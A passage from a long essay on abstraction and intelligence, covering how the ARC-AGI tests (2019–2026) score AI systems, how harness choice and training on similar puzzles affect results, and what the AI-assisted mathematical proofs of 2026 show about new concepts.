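This conclusion doesn't follow from irreducibility alone. Economics can't be reduced to physics, but one invention can change both a country's factories and its prices. Similarly, one advance in learning might bring several of the 23 properties at once, even if no single theory explained them all.

The paper treats Chollet's definition as complementary to its own list. His definition describes what a general intelligence can do, and the list describes what it would need in order to do it. If a missing property made a system learn poorly in some area, the system would score lower when measured over a broad enough scope. But a test made of short puzzles can't show whether a system can apply a law consistently over many years or work with people whose aims conflict with its own. *Definitional alignment before capability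 alignment* points out that Chollet's definition also doesn't specify whether solving problems set by others is enough, or whether a general intelligence must also choose its own goals.

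## The ARC-AGI tests from 2019 to 2026

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test alongside his definition in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. One public puzzle includes this pair, where G is green, Y is yellow and dots are black:

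```
. . . . . .         . . . . . .
. . G . . .         . . G . . .
. G . G . .    →    . G Y G . .
. . G . G .         . . G Y G .
. . . G . .         . . . G . .
. . . . . .         . . . . . .
```

The rule is to turn black cells yellow if the green lines enclose them. To find these cells, a program can start from the black cells along the edge of the grid and spread up, down and sideways through neighbouring black cells. Any black cell it never reaches is enclosed. This works for outlines of every size and shape. A narrower rule, which colours only black cells with green on all four sides, also fits this pair but fails on the puzzle's larger outlines.

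### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but made the rules harder. A solver may have to apply several rules in order, or work out that a small shape stands for an instruction about other shapes. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take on average about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first test and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

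ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out what the actions do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The first level of each game is easy, and in later levels the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

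The designers used a form of compression to check that their games were different from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. This check is lenient, because two games with equally long solutions fail it only if those solutions are practically identical. For example, if each game needs a 1,000-line program and the two programs have 900 lines in common, a combined program needs 1,100 lines. That is only 45% shorter than 2,000, so the games pass.

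### Counting actions

For each level, ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions a system takes, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

Thinking is free, and only moves that affect the game count. Suppose the baseline for a level is 10 actions:

| Actions taken | h/a | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25, reduced to 1.15 | 132% |
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 4% |

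The first row follows the formula, although the text of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives 115% as the maximum score for a level. The paper also gives an example of a system that takes 100 actions and scores 1%. This can't happen in official tests, because ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human median, or 50 actions in this example.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, and no game can score more than 100%. A system that completes the first three levels in as many actions as people take and then gets stuck scores 40%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, so a system with a low score may still have finished the games.

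The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 was originally the second-best player on each level, but a lucky early choice could then set the standard for everyone. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* replaced this with the median player, which raised scores by about half a percentage point.

The median covers only people who completed the level, so 100% is a higher standard than it sounds. When ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game beat it. It reports 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48% on these games.

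### From 20% to 100%

A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won the first ARC-AGI competition in 2020, solving about 20% of the private puzzles. Language models did worse for years. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said that scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. Scores in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, which is further training a network on the examples in each new puzzle before it answers. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 reasoned at length before answering.

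According to ARC Prize (2025), the best ARC-AGI-2 score from a single commercial model in December 2025 was 37.6%, by Claude Opus 4.5, and the company Poetiq got 54% with a system that repeatedly refined a model's answers. By July 2026, a little over a year after the test's release, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

On ARC-AGI-3, the best model scored 0.50% in March 2026. Completing the first of five levels at human speed earns 6.7%, so models rarely got even that far. The table uses ARC Prize's *Results* to show how quickly this changed. That page doesn't list the harness, so the last column draws on other reports.

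| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Harness for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% | Provider adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% | Provider adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% | Probably provider adapter |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% | Provider adapter |

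These models run in their developers' data centres. ARC Prize's annual competition is a separate contest for open-source systems, which must run without internet access and so can't use GPT or Claude. ARC Prize scheduled the announcement of the 2026 results for 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won on ARC-AGI-2 by solving 91.25% of the private puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams also passed 85%. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize for that test remained unclaimed.

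### Is memory part of intelligence?

GPT-6 Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter but 62.7% with the standard harness. The scores differ because the two setups differ in what the model can remember.

The standard harness carries the model's visible reply over to the next turn but discards its private reasoning after every move. According to OpenAI's description in July, it also drops the oldest messages once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the conversation can hold about 42 frames at most. The provider adapter keeps the private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and summarises older parts of the conversation instead of deleting them.

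OpenAI first raised the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth of the previous amount. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder semi-private games, which ARC Prize withholds from the public, though some news coverage compared the two scores.

Many reports made a similar mistake after Astra's release, including The Next Web's own, according to its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. They compared Astra's score using the adapter (99.9%) with GPT-5.6 Sol's score without it (7.8%). With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

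ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with low reasoning effort. This is probably because a model without private reasoning must reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it reasons privately and then loses most of the result. If so, the lower scores in this column partly measure how well Astra uses its visible replies to pass information to itself.

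ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it gives every company's model the same conditions, and that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with them. The choice of harness affects rankings as well as scores. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness at 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra gets 100%.

According to The Decoder, Chollet considers general-purpose settings like OpenAI's fair if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to all users, as long as the settings and the cost are reported clearly. This seems right, because the retained reasoning contains only what the model worked out for itself, not outside knowledge of the game. The people in ARC Prize's tests also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, and few of them could have learned a game otherwise.

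When a harness contains strategies for the games, its designers have done some of the thinking. ARC Prize found an example in a harness from Duke University, whose developers had worked on three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of a fourth game, but in a fifth the model scored 0% with or without it. The strategies happened to suit only one of the two unfamiliar games, so a high score with such a harness may reflect its designers' thinking more than the model's ability.

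The standard harness is still useful for studying abstraction because a model that loses its private reasoning has to write down what matters about a game, and researchers can read what it writes.

### What Astra wrote down

Astra's notes were unusually compact. In a game called s5i5, where coloured mechanisms grow and shrink, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 are the numbers of two colours. In another, wa30, it recorded the turn and then "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". ARC Prize describes the notation as algebraic shorthand that Astra made up as it played. It had seen other models write similar but less precise notes.

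A frame of 4,096 cells in 16 colours takes 16,384 bits to record in full. The note from wa30 takes 15: 12 for the player's position, 1 for whether the player is carrying something, and 2 for the direction. Walls and other objects need their own notes, but only when they change.

As with the four-state Markov chain, a coarse description like this works only if it contains enough to predict what happens next. Astra checked whether its own descriptions did when ARC Prize tested it in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for finding routes, then others for combat and the guards' patrols. It wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. For the more complicated games, it built small libraries.

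Astra also played efficiently. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A player that needs so few moves must be able to predict the results of most moves before making them, rather than finding solutions by trial and error in the game. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. The finding supports the assumption behind step 4 of the argument, that finding the right description is the hard part and the rest is routine.

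However, the readable shorthand comes from games in which Astra had to rely on its notes, while the 96% figure comes from the adapter, where its reasoning is hidden. Astra may have used the same kind of description in both, but the scores don't show whether it did, or how much searching it did in its hidden reasoning. Running the 55 semi-private games with the adapter at high effort cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they solved.

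Other developers have succeeded by making models write explicit descriptions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what it has seen, and uses it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored 99% on the public games. This score is somewhat inflated because the team used a second model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema under the same rerun policy, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several other systems that also build and test a program of the rules and score near 100% on these games.

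These results are good evidence that explicit, testable models of a game help. They are weaker evidence that language models form such models unprompted, because people built this method into the harness. The results also come from public games, which are easier than the private ones and which the developers could study.

The offline competition avoids the second problem by using private games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on a compressed version of the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. As it plays, each agent saves the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts it may need again in files that outlast the model's limited working memory. Without training on the test games, the entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using a single graphics card for nine hours. Frieder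 attributes the result to many design choices working together, so it isn't clear how much the saved rules contributed.

In all these cases, the reuse takes place within one game. A rule learned on level 2 helps on level 5, but the designers tried to make each game different. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests whether a system can form an abstraction quickly and apply it to harder versions of the same problem. It reveals little about whether a system can reuse an abstraction in a different field, such as by applying the inverse square law from gravity to sound.

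### Had the models seen it before?

ARC Prize tries to keep its private puzzles secret, but secrecy doesn't prevent a developer from training on similar ones. A model can make up new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and learn from the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, one the model has never seen may still resemble those it trained on. ARC Prize believes this has happened with its first two tests, whether or not developers intended it.

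The best evidence that a model was trained on ARC-AGI data comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI files represent each colour by a number, and ARC Prize's prompt gave the model only the numbers, without mentioning colours or the name of the test. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours the test assigns to those numbers, so its training data must have included ARC-AGI material. This doesn't show how much the training raised its score, since knowing that 3 means green isn't enough to work out the rule of a new puzzle.

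*ARC Prize 2025* treats such cases as a new kind of overfitting that depends on a model's knowledge. Ordinary overfitting means memorising particular examples. Here, the model can reason about examples it has never seen, but only in a field that its training covered thoroughly. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper contrasts this with human reasoning, which it describes as independent of knowledge of a field. The studies of expertise and analogy that Kilov cites show that this claim is too strong.

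Scores from late 2026 suggest that the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 no longer reveal much about how well a system copes with something new. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, Sonnet scored 83.9% and Inkling 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, which uses games, Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling 2.55%. The two may have used different harnesses, and long games also require skills that short puzzles don't. But so large a difference would be surprising if both models had solved the grid puzzles mainly through a general ability to learn new rules.

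ARC Prize made only 25 of the 135 games public and gave the private ones different mechanics, which makes it harder to prepare for the test by copying the examples. Developers can still invent thousands of other games for training, and ARC Prize has no way to measure how much a commercial model has trained on such games.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Even on a new puzzle, a correct answer doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule. In the puzzle with green outlines, someone who colours only the cells that have green on all four sides will get a test grid right if every enclosed area is a single cell.

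Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published ConceptARC in 2023 to test whether a program that solves a puzzle understands the concept behind it. The puzzles are simpler than those in ARC-AGI-1 but similar in style, and they come in groups, each built around one of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside or same and different. A solver that understands "inside" should be able to handle most of the puzzles in that group. One that solves a single puzzle and fails on the others has probably found a trick. People did far better than GPT-4 and the best programs from the 2020 competition.

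By 2025, scores alone no longer distinguished the best models from people. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Mitchell's group therefore asked models, including o3, for both the answer and the rule they had used. When given the grids as text, some models were as accurate as people. But their stated rules often relied on superficial features of the examples, and captured the intended concept considerably less often than people's rules did.

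With images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but many of their rules were the intended ones, and the models had trouble applying them. Scores therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and underestimated it with images.

This is a serious objection to using scores as a measure of abstraction, but it has weaknesses. A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, just as people sometimes wrongly explain their own choices. An unintended rule isn't always a bad one, because a few examples can fit several reasonable rules. The results also come from models that scored much lower on ARC-AGI than those of late 2026.

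Shortcuts should be less effective in ARC-AGI-3. A player with a wrong idea of how a key works may get through the first level, but later levels put the same mechanism in new combinations, and every failed plan adds to the number of actions. Astra was efficient on nearly all levels, so it probably wasn't relying on superficial rules there. A direct test would be to stop a game partway through, ask the model what an untried action would do in a position it hadn't seen, and compare its answers with those of people at the same point.

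### What a perfect score means for the definition

ARC-AGI-3 is a good measure of the learner's experience, one part of Chollet's definition of intelligence, because it counts every action. It controls less well for prior knowledge, because a developer can train a model on similar games even if the test's games require only core knowledge.

The scores of late 2026 have two possible explanations. If the private games were unfamiliar to the best models, those models can now learn a simple new game with less experience than a typical successful player, and by Chollet's standard they are highly intelligent within that range of tasks. If the models had trained on enough similar games, the test has failed to measure intelligence as Chollet defines it, though the definition itself is unaffected. The compact notes, the efficient play and the poor game scores of models that do well on the grid puzzles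 favour the first explanation, but nobody can rule out the second without knowing what the models trained on.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization and does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence. When it launched the test, it said that even a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence. This is fair, because the games are short and have unchanging rules and fixed goals, while the definition covers any skill that a person can learn. But ARC Prize also describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target, and it selects tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Each new test will therefore show a gap when it appears, whatever AI can do elsewhere. How long the gap lasts is more informative. On the first test, it lasted about five years, until o3. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, though the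 change of harness accounts for part of that rise.

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it targets what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. ARC Prize has also said that it is looking for ways to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Such a test will be harder to score than a game, where testers can count moves. To judge whether an idea is new, they need to know what the system had already learned, which they have so far been unable to measure.

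## New concepts in mathematics: definitions, and the AI proofs of 2026

Mathematicians leave an unusually good record of what they reuse. A definition names a description, and every later definition, theorem or proof that relies on it uses that name. Anyone can therefore check whether a new idea, the kind of thing ARC-AGI-4 aims to test for, was useful elsewhere.

### A chain of definitions

Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a favourite example of definitions that build on each other. Most of it fits in five lines:

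- A *magma* is a set with an operation ∗ that combines any two members into a member.
- A *semigroup* is a magma in which (a ∗ b) ∗ c = a ∗ (b ∗ c).
- A *monoid* is a semigroup with a member e such that e ∗ a = a ∗ e = a for every a.
- A *group* is a monoid in which every a has a partner b such that a ∗ b = b ∗ a = e.
- An *abelian group* is a group in which a ∗ b = b ∗ a.

Without the other four names, the last line becomes: "An abelian group is a set with an operation ∗ that combines any two members into a member, in which (a ∗ b) ∗ c = a ∗ (b ∗ c), some member e satisfies e ∗ a = a ∗ e = a for every a, every a has a partner b such that a ∗ b = b ∗ a = e, and a ∗ b = b ∗ a."

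These definitions are abstractions because they leave out what the members are. The integers form an abelian group under addition, with 0 as e. Sequences of twists on a Rubik's Cube also form a group, with "do nothing" as e, but not an abelian one, because the order of twists matters. Whatever follows from a definition holds for every case, so it doesn't have to be proved again for integers or for cubes. For example, no monoid can have two different members that act as e, because if e and f both did, then e = e ∗ f = f.

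This chain grows by only one condition per line. A chain grows much faster when each definition uses the previous one twice. After ten steps, the last definition unfolds into 1,024 copies of the first, and after 300 steps into about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### How far Mathlib unfolds

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, measured this growth in Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Their version had 463,719 elements, mostly definitions, lemmas and theorems. They worked out three numbers for each:

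- *Wrapped length*: how many tokens the element takes as written, using names.
- *Unwrapped length*: how many basic terms it takes after unfolding every name.
- *Depth*: the longest chain of names between the element and the basic terms.

An element's unwrapped length is the sum of the unwrapped lengths of everything it refers to, counted once per reference. If an element refers three times to something with an unwrapped length of 1,000 terms and twice to something with an unwrapped length of 500, its own unwrapped length is 4,000. A theorem's proof counts as part of the theorem, so each citation of the theorem adds the unwrapped length of its whole proof.

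The typical wrapped length stayed between about 50 and 120 tokens at almost every depth, down to about 300 levels. Unwrapped length roughly doubled with each level. One result about vector bundles takes 7 tokens to write but unwraps to about 10⁴⁸ basic terms. The longest element, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ terms, although Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman give its written length as about 600 lines. The whole of Mathlib is nearly 2 million lines long, according to *Sequencelib* (2026).

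To explain the pattern, Aksenov and colleagues compare two simple languages, both monoids. In the first, the order of symbols doesn't matter. Its simplest case is counting with strokes, where 999 takes 999 strokes. With names for ten and a hundred, it takes 27 symbols: nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones. Adding names for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 is enough to write 999,999 in 54 symbols. The range of numbers that can be written briefly therefore grows exponentially with the number of names.

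In the second language, order matters, as in strings of the letters a and b. There are over a million strings of 20 letters, so even with 100 names (including the two letters), some strings take at least four names to write. Some strings of 200 letters take at least 31. Names shorten the typical string by a constant factor at best, and Aksenov and colleagues prove that this holds even if the number of names of each length grows polynomially with that length.

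Mathlib behaves like the first language, even though order matters in a formal proof, as it does in the second. Aksenov and colleagues infer that the mathematics people discover and value is a thin, compressible part of all the mathematics that follows from the axioms. Much of the rest probably can't be shortened by any definition. For instance, some long logical formulas are false under every assignment of true and false to their variables, and computer scientists believe that the shortest proof of this is exponentially long for a typical formula of this kind.

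*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, a 2024 essay, asked what compression could mean in mathematics, which has no observations to compress. The Mathlib figures suggest that a good concept compresses other mathematics. But the figures are better evidence about how mathematicians work than about mathematics itself, because Mathlib's contributors split long entries into short ones as a matter of good practice, and a large, well-kept software library might show the same pattern.

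Definitions also account for less of the compression than the chain from magma to abelian group suggests. When Aksenov and colleagues kept only the definition-like elements as names, they found little compression, so most of it seems to come from citing earlier results. They could not identify which elements are essential, and they call this a central problem. They also leave open whether an AI system could efficiently propose useful new definitions as it explores mathematics.

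### Old ideas in a new combination

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of 1/2. The weaker *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* states only that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1.

OpenAI published an AI proof of the weaker statement in October 2026. Mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), it needed none and instead revealed hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, who helped pioneer some of the techniques it uses, was among the number theorists who worked through the proof. He called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

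A new starting point can matter as much as a new combination. Physics World describes a problem posed by Paul Erdős that people had worked on for 60 years, always starting from his framing in terms of probability. A language model started from a different framing and solved the problem in less than a page. As with Korf's Eight Puzzle, the right description made the solution short, but in this case the description came from the model.

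### A new code for Unique Games

The Unique Games Conjecture is about satisfying many constraints at once. The task is to colour the points of a network in which every line has a rule, so that the colour at one end fixes the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point and following the lines. The conjecture states that if the best colouring obeys only 99% of the rules, finding one that obeys even 1% can be extremely hard, given enough colours. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls it an "iconic question" in the study of how hard problems are.

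OpenAI released a proof in October, along with a version verified in Lean. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, read it that night and texted her impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson. He published them in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" using a recursive construction.

A code here is a redundant way to write a message, which lets a test check whether the whole is genuine by reading a few symbols. The usual choice, the *long code*, records the answer to every possible yes-or-no question about the message. A three-bit message has eight possible values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such questions and the codeword has 256 bits. The long code is a reusable concept, since researchers have built proofs of hardness on it since the 1990s. Moshkovitz reported that the new code was neither the long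 code nor its more compact relative, the short code.

This is the best candidate among these proofs for a new concept, but the paper presented it badly. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. To learn what the code's test guarantees, she had to ask OpenAI's Astra, which pieced the answer together from claims throughout the paper. A definition is useful to others largely because they can rely on a short statement of what it guarantees and ignore how it works. The model had built the object without supplying that statement. Moshkovitz also suspects that a proof using a more natural code may exist, in which case the new one might be a detour. These were first impressions, though, and she expected researchers to learn a lot from it.

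### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, more than eight times the length of Mathlib. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that two independent proof checkers accepted it.

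The proof's length is poor evidence that Claude succeeded by sheer persistence. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as admitting that he had made the proof long for fun and that most of it was probably unnecessary. A shortened version followed within five days.

The central idea came from Stepanov's older proof of a similar statement about *function fields*, number systems made of polynomials and their fractions. That proof depends on the *multiplicity* of zeros (x² has a double zero at 0, and x³ a triple one). Finding multiplicity normally involves differentiation, which has no obvious meaning for whole numbers. Alpöge steered the work towards a setting where something could replace differentiation, and Claude suggested how far to take this approach. The replacement is a long chain of *theta lifts*, an established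 way to turn one highly symmetric function into another. For sums over primes up to x, the chain has about √x links, or about 1,000 when x is a million. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* shows how the proof combines these chains with Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of equations by matrices, and with bounds related to Iwasawa theory, another branch of number theory.

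Mathematicians had named all these ingredients long before 2026. The transfer from function fields to whole numbers is the kind of analogy that Krakauer and colleagues admire in the inverse square law, on a much larger scale, though a person and a machine made it together. The chain that stands in for multiplicity may deserve to be called a new concept, but experts need a compact account of what such a chain guarantees before they can judge. Rubinstein's guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, shows that they were still far from having one in late November. After 265 pages, it had reduced the key inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms and proved none of them outright.

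De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. The Riemann hypothesis is proved by the ordinary standard, however few people read the proof. Their argument is stronger for concepts, because a concept hasn't served its purpose until someone else can apply it, whereas a theorem can be true even if nobody understands why.

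### New abstractions, or old ones used well?

The new code and the chain of theta lifts support the view that machines now form abstractions of their own. A more dramatic example may follow. On 7 December, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had settled a long list of major problems in number theory, including the abc conjecture. "The key thing searched for and eventually found was the right definition," he wrote (quoted in Woit, 2026, *The Singularity*). But the announcement included neither the definition nor the proofs. Lausson (2026), in *« C'est énorme pour la théorie des nombres »*, counted 41 files, all without proofs.

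Woit thinks it would mark a new era if AI had found fundamental definitions that the leading number theorist Peter Scholze and his collaborators could not. In a comment on Woit's post, the mathematician Yiannis Sakellaridis guessed that the definition is a version of *shtukas* for ordinary numbers. Shtukas are geometric objects from which many such results already follow over function fields. On this more modest reading, much of the credit would belong to Scholze and others, and AI would still be far from doing research autonomously.

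The quasi-Riemann proof is the strongest evidence for the opposite view, that much can be proved without new concepts. After an earlier round of results, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

However, a proof that introduces no new abstractions still relies on existing ones. If a theorem in Mathlib can unfold into 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms, no machine could find or even write down such a proof without names for its parts. The AI proofs therefore support the claim that advanced mathematics requires abstraction. They provide less support for the claim that intelligence consists in *forming* abstractions, because people had already formed most of the ones involved. Most mathematicians would call it intelligent to pick the right few out of thousands of existing concepts and see how they fit together. A defender of the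 abstraction view could reply that seeing the fit requires a more general description that covers those concepts. That may be so, but the finished proof doesn't show whether the model had one.

### What later reuse would show

Hundreds of papers will probably cite the Unique Games theorem, since many results about the limits of approximation had assumed the conjecture. Those citations will show that the theorem is useful, which researchers already knew before it was proved. To show that the proof contained a new abstraction, researchers would have to use its code to prove something else. They would have to do the same with the chains of theta lifts.

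Reuse is also better evidence when the new problem is further from the original. Cook (2026), in *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, reported progress on a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis nine days after Alpöge's announcement. If that work uses the same chains, it reuses them on a closely related problem. A use in another branch of mathematics, by people outside Anthropic, would be much stronger evidence, especially if it made the new proof shorter even after counting the effort of learning the method. As with LEGO-Prover's lemmas, it would also help to know whether the later authors could have done as well without the method.

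Another test is possible because Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the theorem VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. It states that the permanent of a matrix, unlike the similar-looking determinant, can't be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give different lower bounds on the number of operations. If experts found the same new idea at the centre of both, this would favour Wentworth's view that different minds converge on the same abstractions, although the match could also be explained by the models having learned from much the same mathematics. Readers have begun to extract the ideas from the proofs. One commenter on Woit's post had written his own explanation of a VP ≠ VNP proof and was surprised by the beauty of its approach.

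Reuse still wouldn't fully settle who deserves the credit. If people spend a year turning the Unique Games code into a clean definition and others then build on it, the people who wrote the definition will have partly created the useful abstraction. A lack of reuse would be even harder to interpret, because the code might be a one-off trick or mathematicians might never have worked out how to read it. AI systems might also reuse it in Lean proofs that nobody reads, so a search for reuse has to cover those proofs as well as published papers.
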